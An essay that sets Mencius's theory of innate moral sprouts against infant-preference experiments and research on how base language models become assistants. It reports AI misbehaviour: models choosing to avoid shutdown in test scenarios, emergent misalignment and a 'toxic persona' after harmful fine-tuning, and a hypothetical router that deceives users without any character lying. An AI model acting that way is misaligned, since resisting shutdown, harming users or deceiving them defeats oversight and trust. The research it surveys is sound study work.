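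The two lists overlap. Compassion matches the module for suffering, and deference matches the one for authority. Disdain partly resembles the reaction to impurity, since the beggar who refuses the food seems to feel that eating it would degrade him. Mencius has no sprout for fairness or group loyalty, and Haidt has no module for approval and disapproval, presumably because people can approve or disapprove of things in all five of his categories.

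The theory fits Mencius's example of the child at the well, because the onlooker's alarm is sudden and he doesn't choose to feel it. Haidt also borrows the psychologist Gary Marcus's idea that genes supply a first draft of the mind, which experience then revises, so an inborn reaction can still change. But a module alone doesn't explain what Mencius describes, because he expects compassion to grow into benevolence, and a reaction like ducking doesn't grow into anything. A quick reaction also isn't necessarily inborn, since experienced drivers have learned to brake quickly.

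Flanagan and Williams also ask whether the theory would have any consequences for ethics if it were true. Haidt's list gives a reason to doubt that it would. The list includes loyalty to one's own group, which can grow into devotion or into hatred of foreigners, and learning that this loyalty is inborn would not settle which we should encourage.

### The hill and the box

The best-known experiments on babies began with a study that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. They showed six- and ten-month-olds a character with eyes that repeatedly tried and failed to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. The researchers repeated the scenes until the babies lost interest, then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one each baby would reach for. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve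 six-month-olds chose the helper. If the babies had been choosing at random, they would have favored the helper this strongly less than twice in a million tries.

The babies had no connection with the climber, just as the onlooker has none with the child at the well, and they had nothing to gain if the climber reached the top. The result therefore seemed to support Mencius.

In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn tried other stories. In one, a puppet struggles to lift the lid of a clear box with a toy inside. One puppet helps to open the box, and another slams the lid shut. Twelve of sixteen nine-month-olds chose the helper. This is much weaker evidence than the hill result, because random choices would favour the helper at least this strongly about one time in twenty-six. However, babies showed no such preference when a pair of pliers replaced the struggling puppet, which suggests that they were not just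 responding to the lid.

### Helping or bouncing

Chance cannot explain the 2007 result, but the climber's bouncing might. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, and babies like bouncing. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested that the babies had simply come to link the helper with this pleasant sight. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer.

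Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, answered that babies can recognise help only if they can tell what the climber is trying to do. Hamlin compared the effect of the bounce with that of the climber's gaze and concluded that the gaze mattered, because babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal. This defence is reasonable, since pushing a climber uphill helps it only if it wants to go up, but it also means that the preference depends on details as small as the direction of a toy's eyes.

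Scarf and colleagues think a similar explanation could apply to the box story, which also contains striking sights and sounds that accompany only one puppet. The result with the pliers is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because babies may find the same event less interesting when no animal is involved.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers at the Central European University in Budapest ran the box story experiment twice, as reported in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015). The first team followed the published method as closely as it could, with a lion that wanted the toy and two dogs in different shirts. Fifteen of 24 nine-month-olds chose the helper, which is not reliably more than half. The researchers then asked Hamlin for advice, and a second team used new puppets, played soft music,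 let the babies get used to the curtain, and followed a detailed script for offering the choice. This time 12 of 24 chose the helper.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment. They used animated videos that Brandon Woo and Hamlin had made, and sent Hamlin recordings of a pilot study so that they could correct their procedure before the main test. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper. The infants were older than those in the 2007 study, and six scenes may have been too few for them. Their attention had fallen by only 22%, while Hamlin's earlier studies had continued until it fell by half. But infants whose attention fell further were no more likely to choose the helper.

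In these videos the climber bounced before either of the others appeared, so the bounce could not favour the helper. The climber's eyes also pointed to the top of the hill. Scarf's explanation predicts no preference, which is what Schlingloff and colleagues found, while Hamlin's predicts a preference for the helper. Yet when Woo and Hamlin used the same videos in their own laboratory, 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. Schlingloff and colleagues point to a review of 26 studies, which found that Hamlin and collaborators tend to get larger effects than independent laboratories do. They may be better at running a delicate experiment, or they may influence the babies in some way that nobody has noticed.

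To settle the matter, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), including Hamlin, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and had usable results from 567. About 49% of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper. Other babies watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and about 56% of them chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

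This is the best evidence about the hill experiment, because the researchers fixed their methods in advance and tested far more babies than anyone before them. Why they found no effect is less clear. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the wider project that included the study, say the cause could be the babies, the method or some effect of the Covid-19 pandemic. Babies who had met few people during lockdowns may have been too wary of the stranger holding out the puppets to choose freely. But the pandemic can't explain the failures in Budapest, which came before it.

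### Looking instead of reaching

More recently, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin had more success with a different story and measure. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), they tested 24 babies at home over video calls. The babies watched a bear drop its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. Then both rabbits appeared on the screen for thirty seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?" On average, the babies looked at the helper for 10.06 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.58, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

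Woo and colleagues suggest two reasons why looking might reveal a preference that reaching misses. A baby reaches once, for one puppet or the other, so a moment's distraction can decide the result, whereas researchers add up looking time over half a minute. Reaching also requires the baby to take something from an unfamiliar adult, while a baby at home can look at a screen from a parent's lap.

These suggestions are sensible, but they don't show that the babies *liked* the helper. McMillan and colleagues point out that babies may look longer at something because they are surprised, interested or confused, and researchers can rarely tell which. People of all ages stare at things they would not want to touch. The ball story also has a version of the bouncing problem, since the helper's scenes end with the bear catching a ball that rolls across the stage, while in the hinderer's scenes the ball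 disappears. Woo and colleagues did not run a version with a lifeless object in place of the bear, so the babies may have been looking for the rabbit that goes with the rolling ball.

The difference may also have come from the setting rather than the looking, since the babies were at home. According to the notes to It's Innate's *Episode 32*, a podcast interview, Hamlin has recently struggled to repeat classic findings in the laboratory but not online. If the setting matters that much, a laboratory may be a poor place to find out what babies care about, or an online study may let in influences that a laboratory keeps out. For example, parents on a video call are supposed to look away from the screen, but they are harder to supervise.

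Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the preference, if it is one, is easily disrupted. In the first, one of the rabbits behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. By one measure the babies still looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, but only 27 of 48 babies did so. In the second, the exception came first, and 35 of 69 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. Real people are less consistent than the rabbits, since even a loving mother sometimes takes a toy away. Mencius could accept this, because he expected the beginnings of virtue to be weak. But babies who can't yet cope with one exception in five will have trouble judging the people around them.

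### Babies five days old

By eleven months, a baby's parents have picked it up, fed it and handed back its toys thousands of times. The baby may have learned from this that people who give things back are good to have around. If so, its preference for helpers comes from its life as somebody's child, as a defender of the role view would say.

*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this problem by testing babies five days old. The babies saw two simple cartoons side by side. In both, a grey ball moves up a slope and slips back, as though it were trying to reach the top. A second ball then pushes it up in one cartoon and down in the other. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, for an average of 45.6 seconds against 30.1. When the first ball lay still until the second one pushed it, only 6 of 18 looked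 longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the main test with 18 more newborns, and again 14 looked longer at the helping. They had also planned to repeat the version with the still ball, but Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

*Kindness counts*, UBC Psychology's announcement of the study, quotes Hamlin as saying that the result could reveal "something really important about human nature". Mencius would have welcomed the result, since he thought people were born with moral dispositions. The babies were only five days old, so it is very hard to believe that anyone had taught them about helping.

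It is also hard to be sure that they were responding to help. In the helping cartoon, both balls end up moving the same way, while in the other, the second ball works against the first. A baby who liked watching things move together would look longer at the helping without recognizing it as help. The lifeless ball doesn't rule this out, because it makes no movement of its own for the second ball to join or oppose. Geraci and colleagues themselves say that infants' early responses may be social without being moral. In another of their experiments, one ball moved towards or away from another, and 14 of 18 newborns looked longer at the approach, although coming closer is not in itself kind.

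### Liking helpers and feeling compassion

Even if future studies confirm that babies everywhere prefer helpers, this would be evidence about how babies judge others, which is different from compassion. A compassionate baby would care about the climber, but the experimenters have babies choose between the helper and the hinderer, and a baby could pick the helper without caring what happens to the climber. Schlingloff and colleagues describe one popular explanation of the preference, that it lets infants recognise people who might cooperate with them. Someone who lived only for himself, as Yang Zhu recommended, would also have reason to prefer helpers.

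The experiments relate most closely to the sprout of approval and disapproval, the one for which Mencius offered no thought experiment, so they could be a useful addition to his case. But wanting to be near someone isn't quite the same as approving of them, since people can enjoy a charming liar's company without approving of the liar.

Studies of newborns' crying provide better evidence about compassion. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more distressed at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own crying or other matched sounds. Some researchers consider this a primitive form of empathy. Mencius would have wanted more evidence, because he specified that the onlooker at the well is not alarmed out of dislike for the child's cries. The comparison with the baby's own crying shows that loudness isn't the whole explanation, but another baby's cry might just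 be an especially unpleasant noise.

Geraci and colleagues also cite work in which three-month-old infants showed concern for others in distress, and those who showed more concern were more helpful later. This resembles a sprout more than anything in the puppet shows does, because it is a feeling for the one who suffers and seems to lead to helping. But three months is long enough for other people to have had some influence. A baby whose parents comfort it whenever it cries may learn to associate crying with concern.

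Experience can shape even very reliable preferences in the first year. McMillan and colleagues describe a study in 67 laboratories which confirmed that babies prefer the high, sing-song speech that many adults use with them. But the preference was stronger in babies growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, than in babies learning other languages. A firm preference for helpers might likewise depend partly on what babies are used to.

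The same methods have also produced results that fit Mencius's view less well. In a 2013 study, Hamlin, Neha Mahajan and colleagues gave infants a choice of two foods and then showed them puppets that shared their taste or didn't. The infants preferred characters who were kind to the puppets that shared their taste, but they also preferred characters who harmed the puppets with the opposite taste. The doubts about reaching apply here too. But if the hill experiment is evidence of an inborn sprout of goodness, this study may also be evidence of an inborn sprout of something worse, which Mencius's list doesn't include.

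Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found in 2014 that small children were much more willing to help an adult after a few minutes of playing back and forth with that adult than after playing alongside the adult. Ames could reasonably say that the children's kindness began in the relationship. But a few minutes is too short to teach a child to be helpful, so the play must have drawn on some readiness to help that they already had. The children were at least a year old, though, so the experiment can't show whether they were born with that readiness or had learned it at home.

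## Do a base model's dispositions underlie the assistant persona?

It would be unethical to raise a child outside all relationships to see whether compassion still appears, and even a five-day-old baby already has the role of someone's child. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, allow a cleaner comparison because developers train them in stages and give them the role of a helpful assistant only in a later stage. If the developers keep a copy from before that stage, known as a base model, researchers can search it for the beginnings of the assistant's character.

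This research is about machines, not Mencius. The comparison between a base model's dispositions and his sprouts is only an analogy, and parts of it fail.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict how texts continue, including books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting what people write requires some grasp of what people are like. Their example is a story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A program probably couldn't continue this story sensibly without representing what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the word *persona* for a character that a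 model can simulate in this way.

A base model can serve as a crude assistant. Given a text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, it continues with what an assistant would probably say next. In the second stage, post-training, developers use many such conversations to adjust the model so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

The persona selection model is a theory that a base model can already simulate a huge number of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues say that others had the idea before them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes post-training as fleshing out the Assistant without "fundamentally changing its nature".

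On this theory, the Assistant is a different kind of thing from the language model, much as Hamlet is different from Shakespeare. We can discuss what Hamlet wants without supposing that Shakespeare wanted it too. So the Assistant could be kind even if nothing in the base model was.

### What the base model already contains

The best evidence that the Assistant derives from earlier characters comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three post-trained models play 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and sea monsters, and recorded the models' internal activity while they replied. The main way in which this activity differed between characters was much the same in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near one end of the range, ghosts and bards were near the other, and the ordinary Assistant was almost at the extreme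 of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average character to the Assistant the "Assistant Axis".

Lu and colleagues tested whether this axis exists before post-training by giving the base versions of two models openings such as "My job is to". As the models completed these sentences, the researchers shifted their internal activity along the axis. The further they shifted it towards the Assistant, the more often the completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and the less often they described a religious calling. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly" and "kind" became more common. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training added the association with being an AI.

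They also found almost the same space of characters in one base model as in its post-trained version. But they gave the base model the post-trained model's replies instead of having it write its own. The result therefore shows that a base model can distinguish a consultant's prose from a pirate's, but not that it tends to write like either.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to Mencius's list by using Haidt's moral foundations, two of which roughly match the sprouts of compassion and deference. They gave fourteen models, half of them base models, short scenes about each foundation, such as care, and calculated how each model's internal activity differed from its activity on other scenes. They then checked whether this difference also identified Reddit posts that human readers had labelled as involving the same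 foundation. The base models' activity already distinguished the foundations in ways that agreed with the human readers, and post-training rearranged some of these distinctions. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content from a base model's internal activity as reliably as from a post-trained model's.

These distinctions are not yet sprouts, since a swindler can also tell when his victim is frightened and may use this to raise the price. Yu and colleagues also shifted a model's moral answers by strengthening one of the patterns, so the patterns affect what models write. But the researchers had to intervene to produce that shift, while Mencius's onlooker at the well feels alarm without any intervention.

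Some of the Assistant's odder habits also seem to be inherited from the base model. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to train for this, so the most likely source is the training text written by people, who do have bodies.

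### Villains in the cast

A base model can also portray bad characters, and developers can bring them out by accident. Researchers found that a model trained to write code with security holes may then express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that because a malicious person might slip security holes into a stranger's program, training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general.

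When the user in each training example *asks* for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become malicious, as the explanation predicts. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in the school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, labeled a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, the pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining texts. So the harmful training seems to have activated a character that was already available.

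*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this work to four models whose internals anyone can study. After training on a few thousand examples of subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave harmful answers to between 17% and 35% of unrelated questions. After training on the same amount of good advice, they gave almost no harmful answers. Strengthening a single internal pattern in one of the models trained on good advice raised the share of harmful answers to 62%. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect, so the harmful answers were not merely a result of disrupting the model.

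Vetter and colleagues also tried to find where these patterns came from. They searched a million web pages for the passages that activated the patterns most, and found many stories about villains and domination. They then trained models on those pages, perhaps expecting the models to turn bad. The pages did not reliably have this effect, but questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

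This last result is interesting for role ethics. A model may change little when it learns to predict a story about a tyrant, but a good deal when it learns to answer users as a tyrant would, because only the answers belong to the Assistant's role. However, the two sets of training texts also differed in who wrote them, so Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the form or the machine-written wording caused the difference.

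### Does a trained model spring back?

If post-training only refines what was there before, later training might undo it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that aligned models (those trained to behave as people want) tend to return to their pretrained behaviour after further training. They called this tendency "elasticity" and found that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

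Their explanation starts from the fact that a program which predicts a text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely words. A finished model is then like a single compression scheme for two collections of text, a huge one from pretraining and a small one from alignment. If further training forces the scheme to change, the cheapest solution is to do worse on the small collection. Ji and colleagues compare the two collections to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, so

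F = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂,

where k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. The amount of text corresponds to stiffness, and the model's distance from that text corresponds to the stretch. If there is a thousand times more pretraining text than alignment text, the model should move about a thousand times further from the alignment text. The proof depends on simplified assumptions about the data, but it gives a plausible reason why a little extra training can do so much damage.

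One might think that this gives a base model a nature in Xunzi's sense, a bent that returns whenever the pressure comes off. More recent work suggests something less dramatic. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how a model's chance of giving an aligned reply changes during further training. They divide the change into the pull of the new training data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's present state. In the simplest version of their mathematics, the rebound is

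−p × A + (1 − p) × B,

where p is the chance that the reply will be aligned, A measures how narrowly the model's aligned replies concentrate on a few wordings, and B measures the same for its other replies. Suppose A and B are equal. If 90% of the replies are aligned, the rebound is −0.8 × A, which pushes the model towards bad behaviour. If only 10% are aligned, it is +0.8 × A, which pushes the model towards good behaviour by the same amount.

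A very bad model reverses as readily as a very good one, and Huang and colleagues observed reversals in both directions. They also found that a model that has lost its alignment regains it faster than it first acquired it, much as a lapsed pianist relearns the piano faster than a beginner learns it. The model's advantage comes from its earlier alignment training, not from anything it had before that training.

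It is also unclear how much of the behaviour that returns is moral. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two aligned models on harmless examples and measured which ones most damaged the models' safety. The most damaging were those that called for the largest changes to the model. After training on these, the models kept only 62% to 72% of their original safety, compared with 83% to 88% after training on examples that called for moderate changes. The measure was how well safety survives small changes to the model. The most damaging examples also moved the models slightly closer to their pretrained behaviour. But many of them were questions with very short answers, which clashed with the Assistant's habit of writing at length, and a return to one-word answers is not a sign of bad character.

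### What post-training adds

Marks and colleagues also describe a test whose result is hard to explain if post-training only makes the Assistant easier to call up. A user's message tells a model that a coin flip will decide its task. On heads, the model must work out the chance that two dice add up to seven. On tails, it must write a program to calculate how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user flips the coin, and the message ends just before the result. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred most and the second among those it preferred least.

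Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues then tried fifty versions, using different tasks and switching which task went with heads. The model still gave a much higher probability to the side that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

The model was predicting a missing word in the user's message, and post-training had mostly taught it what to write in the Assistant's replies. Even so, the Assistant's preferences affected its prediction of how the coin would land. Marks and colleagues report a similar effect outside of conversations. When they give Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the start of a recipe for a biological weapon, the model always changes the subject.

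The test shows that the post-trained model has a bias the base model lacked, but it doesn't show that the base model had no dispositions. A good predictor should give a coin about even odds, whatever characters it can simulate, so the result doesn't reveal how the base model would have written a character facing those two tasks.

Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity that exist only after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the total. Many relate to the assistant's job, such as refusing a request or answering questions about the model's emotions. Because there are so few, most of the Assistant seems to be inherited from the base model. But Marks and colleagues warn that inherited patterns may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find them more often. A small number of new patterns can also have a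 large effect on the assistant.

### Is anyone behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their theory explains, and they set out several possibilities. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view the language model has goals of its own, which may be nothing like a human's, and the Assistant is a mask it could take off. At the other extreme, the language model is like a computer's operating system. It runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

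On one intermediate view, a second human-like character plays the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully. On another, post-training creates a simple mechanism, a "router", that decides which character replies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to let Alice answer most questions and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he knew nothing about them, so the system would deceive its users even though no character in it lied.

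Marks and colleagues think there is some reason to expect characters to account for most of the assistant's behaviour. Evolution made a bat's wing and a whale's flipper out of the same forelimb, and training probably also adapts what is already there. But programs have learned to play superhuman chess without studying any human games, so training can produce purposeful behaviour with no human character behind it. This may become more likely in language models too as developers do more post-training.

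One observation counts against the shoggoth view, in which a hidden agent wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, but without the formatting that signals a conversation. The model continued with lines of computer code instead of a poem, as though the request had come from the middle of a file. If there were a hidden agent, we might expect to see some sign of it when the Assistant is absent, but usually there is only more text prediction.

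The operating-system view looks a lot like Rosemont and Ames's account of a person, since both describe a character in a role with no self underneath. Something beneath the character still helps determine what the character is like, but Rosemont and Ames would probably treat it as they treat the body. The shoggoth would be a self beneath the role, but it would not fit Mencius's account, which requires whatever exists before the role to be the beginning of something good.

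*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a more modest candidate for a self. It describes the Assistant as a "privileged persona", and uses "persona" only for a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise from one occasion to the next. Many of the characters a model can play are too fleeting to qualify. If this is right, the Assistant has a better claim to a character of its own than the pirate does, but its stability comes largely from training in its role.

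### What each view would lead us to expect

Schwitzgebel argues that what Mencius and Xunzi say about human nature comes down, more or less, to a view of how moral education should go. That makes it easier to apply their views to models, because we can ask what each would lead us to expect from training:

- On Mencius's view, a base model should lean towards its good characters. Developers would mainly have to encourage them, and making a bad assistant would take more work than making a good one.
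- On Gaozi's view, it should lean neither way. Post-training would decide everything, and it would make little difference what the model had learned before.
- On Xunzi's view, it should lean towards its bad characters, and only long and careful training would overcome this.
- On Rosemont and Ames's view, the Assistant's character should come from its dealings with users and hardly exist apart from them.

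In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the most useful experiment for comparing the first three. They pretrained several small language models from scratch, changing only what the models read about AI. Then they gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant could do something good or something bad, such as avoiding a shutdown, and recorded which option each model chose. A model that had read ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time, close to the even split we would expect if Gaozi was right that water in a pool will flow whichever way someone opens a channel.

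Tice and colleagues then added invented documents about well-behaved AIs, amounting to about 1% of the training text, and the rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. A similar quantity of documents about badly behaved AIs raised it only to 51%. On a second set of questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6% and the bad examples did not change it. The models seem to learn good behavior much more readily than bad behavior, which fits Mencius's view of human nature well.

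But a simpler explanation is that the web is already full of stories about murderous computers like HAL 9000, so the models may have learned little new from the extra bad documents. When Tice and colleagues removed most of the text about AI, bad choices on the first set of questions fell to 31%, which suggests that the models had been learning from such stories. A fairer test would start with text that contains neither kind of example and add equal amounts of each.

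The work on emergent misalignment also makes it hard to believe that models lean strongly towards good. Training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice can make a well-behaved model behave badly, and repairing it isn't much harder. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a small amount of training on harmless data can reverse the damage, even when the data has nothing to do with morality. If it is about as easy to push a model one way as the other, Gaozi's whirling water is a better image than Mencius's water running downhill.

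Gaozi's willow analogy is wrong for models, though. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, like carving different pieces of wood with the same knife. Afterwards, even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time. So what a model is like before it gets the role affects how it fills the role.

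One result from Tice and colleagues fits none of the philosophers' accounts. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about *bad* AIs behaved better than the ordinary model. They suggest that training on many descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to single out and remove.

A defender of Xunzi could compare telling a model to play somebody dangerous to Xunzi's thought experiment of removing the laws and watching people rob each other. Lu and colleagues found that such instructions made their three models give harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same kinds of questions without the instructions. However, the instructions asked for a villain as well as removing a restraint. When Lu and colleagues asked for an angel or a demon, the two were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon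 gave more harmful answers. Taking away the Assistant therefore makes room for other characters, some of them wicked, rather than revealing a wicked model underneath.

Xunzi struggled to explain how the first sages became good without teachers. His account doesn't face this problem when applied to an assistant, whose teachers are human beings who had ideas about good behaviour before they built it.

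Role ethics fits a different set of results well. Lu and colleagues ran long conversations on several subjects and tracked the models' positions along the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with code or editing, but drifted away when users confided their emotional troubles or asked them to reflect on their own nature. A model's position after each message depended mostly on what the user had just said, and much less on its previous position. Rosemont and Ames could take this as support, since the Assistant is different with different people. But they also want roles to make people steady, and we would hardly praise a teacher whose character depended so much on the last thing someone said to her. The role of assistant seems to make a model steady only up to a point.

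The coin test is harder for them. In that test the model is completing a user's message, so nobody is asking it to be the Assistant, but the Assistant's preferences show up anyway. Anna, the chemistry teacher, likewise kept her patience after her school closed. But her patience might have come partly from a temper she had before she ever taught, whereas the base model showed no sign of the preference seen in the coin test. The test counts against the idea that the Assistant exists only in its dealings with users, but it doesn't support Mencius, because the role seems to have created the disposition that then spread beyond it.

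### A cast of characters and a handful of sprouts

Mencius's sprouts are all good, but a base model can produce tyrants as well as consultants as characters, and post-training can develop either. An older Chinese view fits this better. The *Lunheng*, a collection of essays from the first century CE, reports that a man named Shi Shuo thought human nature contains both good and bad, and that whichever part we nourish will grow. Scholars usually take him to mean that people are born with a mixture of the two, but Shen Shunfu thinks he meant a nature in which good and bad were not yet separate.

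The view in 6A6 that was supported by examples of good and cruel kings is also close, since it is that human nature can become good or bad. In a 2003 article, Chong argues that Xunzi's position was a version of this view. If so, a base model might fit Xunzi's position better than his slogan suggests, because he could expect it to become good or bad depending on its teachers.

Even Shi Shuo's view doesn't fit perfectly, because he was describing what people are disposed to do, whereas a model's characters are things it is *able* to produce. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. If a base model were given a story in which a man sees a child crawling towards a well, it would probably continue with the man's alarm, because such stories usually go that way. If the narrator were a cold-blooded killer, it would probably continue with no alarm at all. Mencius's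 onlooker can't choose his reaction, because he feels alarm before he has time to think. It would count against Mencius if the onlooker's alarm depended on context as the model's continuation does.

The nearest thing to a sprout may be what Tice and colleagues call an "alignment prior", the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model produces when asked to be a particular character, such as an AI assistant. This is a real tendency, since it exists before post-training and still has an effect afterwards, but it is a tendency to portray AI assistants in a certain way. Tice and colleagues changed it drastically by altering about one document in a hundred. Mencius thought that bad company could damage a person's sprouts, but not that a few extra stories could determine which sprouts the person had.

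Another difference is that a model does not grow by itself. The shoots on Ox Mountain came back overnight because they were alive and it rained, but a model damaged by harmful training stays damaged unless somebody trains it again. Treating elasticity as a kind of regrowth is therefore misleading, because elasticity describes how a model responds to further training.

### Before the role but not before other people

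The analogy holds in one way. Much of the Assistant's character seems to come from dispositions and abilities the model had before anyone gave it the role, as the sprouts are supposed to come before the roles of son and minister. If Rosemont and Ames's thesis meant that nothing in a character can be older than its current role, the Assistant would be a counterexample.

Rosemont and Ames's thesis does not mean that, because they include *all* of a person's roles. A base model learned everything it can do with characters from texts by people writing as parents, doctors, friends, salesmen and enemies, usually to or about somebody else. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant, they found therapists and consultants, which are also roles. So Rosemont and Ames could answer that beneath the Assistant role are only more roles, which the model has picked up second-hand.

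The qualification "second-hand" matters because Rosemont and Ames hold that a daughter becomes who she is by living with particular parents over many years. A base model has only been trained on text about such relationships, and a post-trained assistant will help whoever is typing. It is doubtful that either *lives* a role in the sense Rosemont and Ames require. Models therefore can't confirm their thesis about persons, even where the results seem to fit it.

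Evidence from models also can't settle whether human compassion is untaught. Yu and colleagues say their results suggest that a structured grasp of morality can arise from language alone. This supports the view that social life could have produced the onlooker's alarm, because it shows how much a learner can absorb about moral distinctions from other people's words. But even if morality can be learned this way, human compassion may have a different source.

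To test Mencius's claim on a machine, we would need one that had learned nothing from people. Chess programs that learned by playing against themselves come close. They pursue a goal with great skill, but nobody expects them to be alarmed when a child crawls towards a well. A follower of Xunzi might take this as a sign that compassion has to come from other people, but a newborn baby also differs from a chess program in having a body that can be hurt and ancestors who survived by looking after children.
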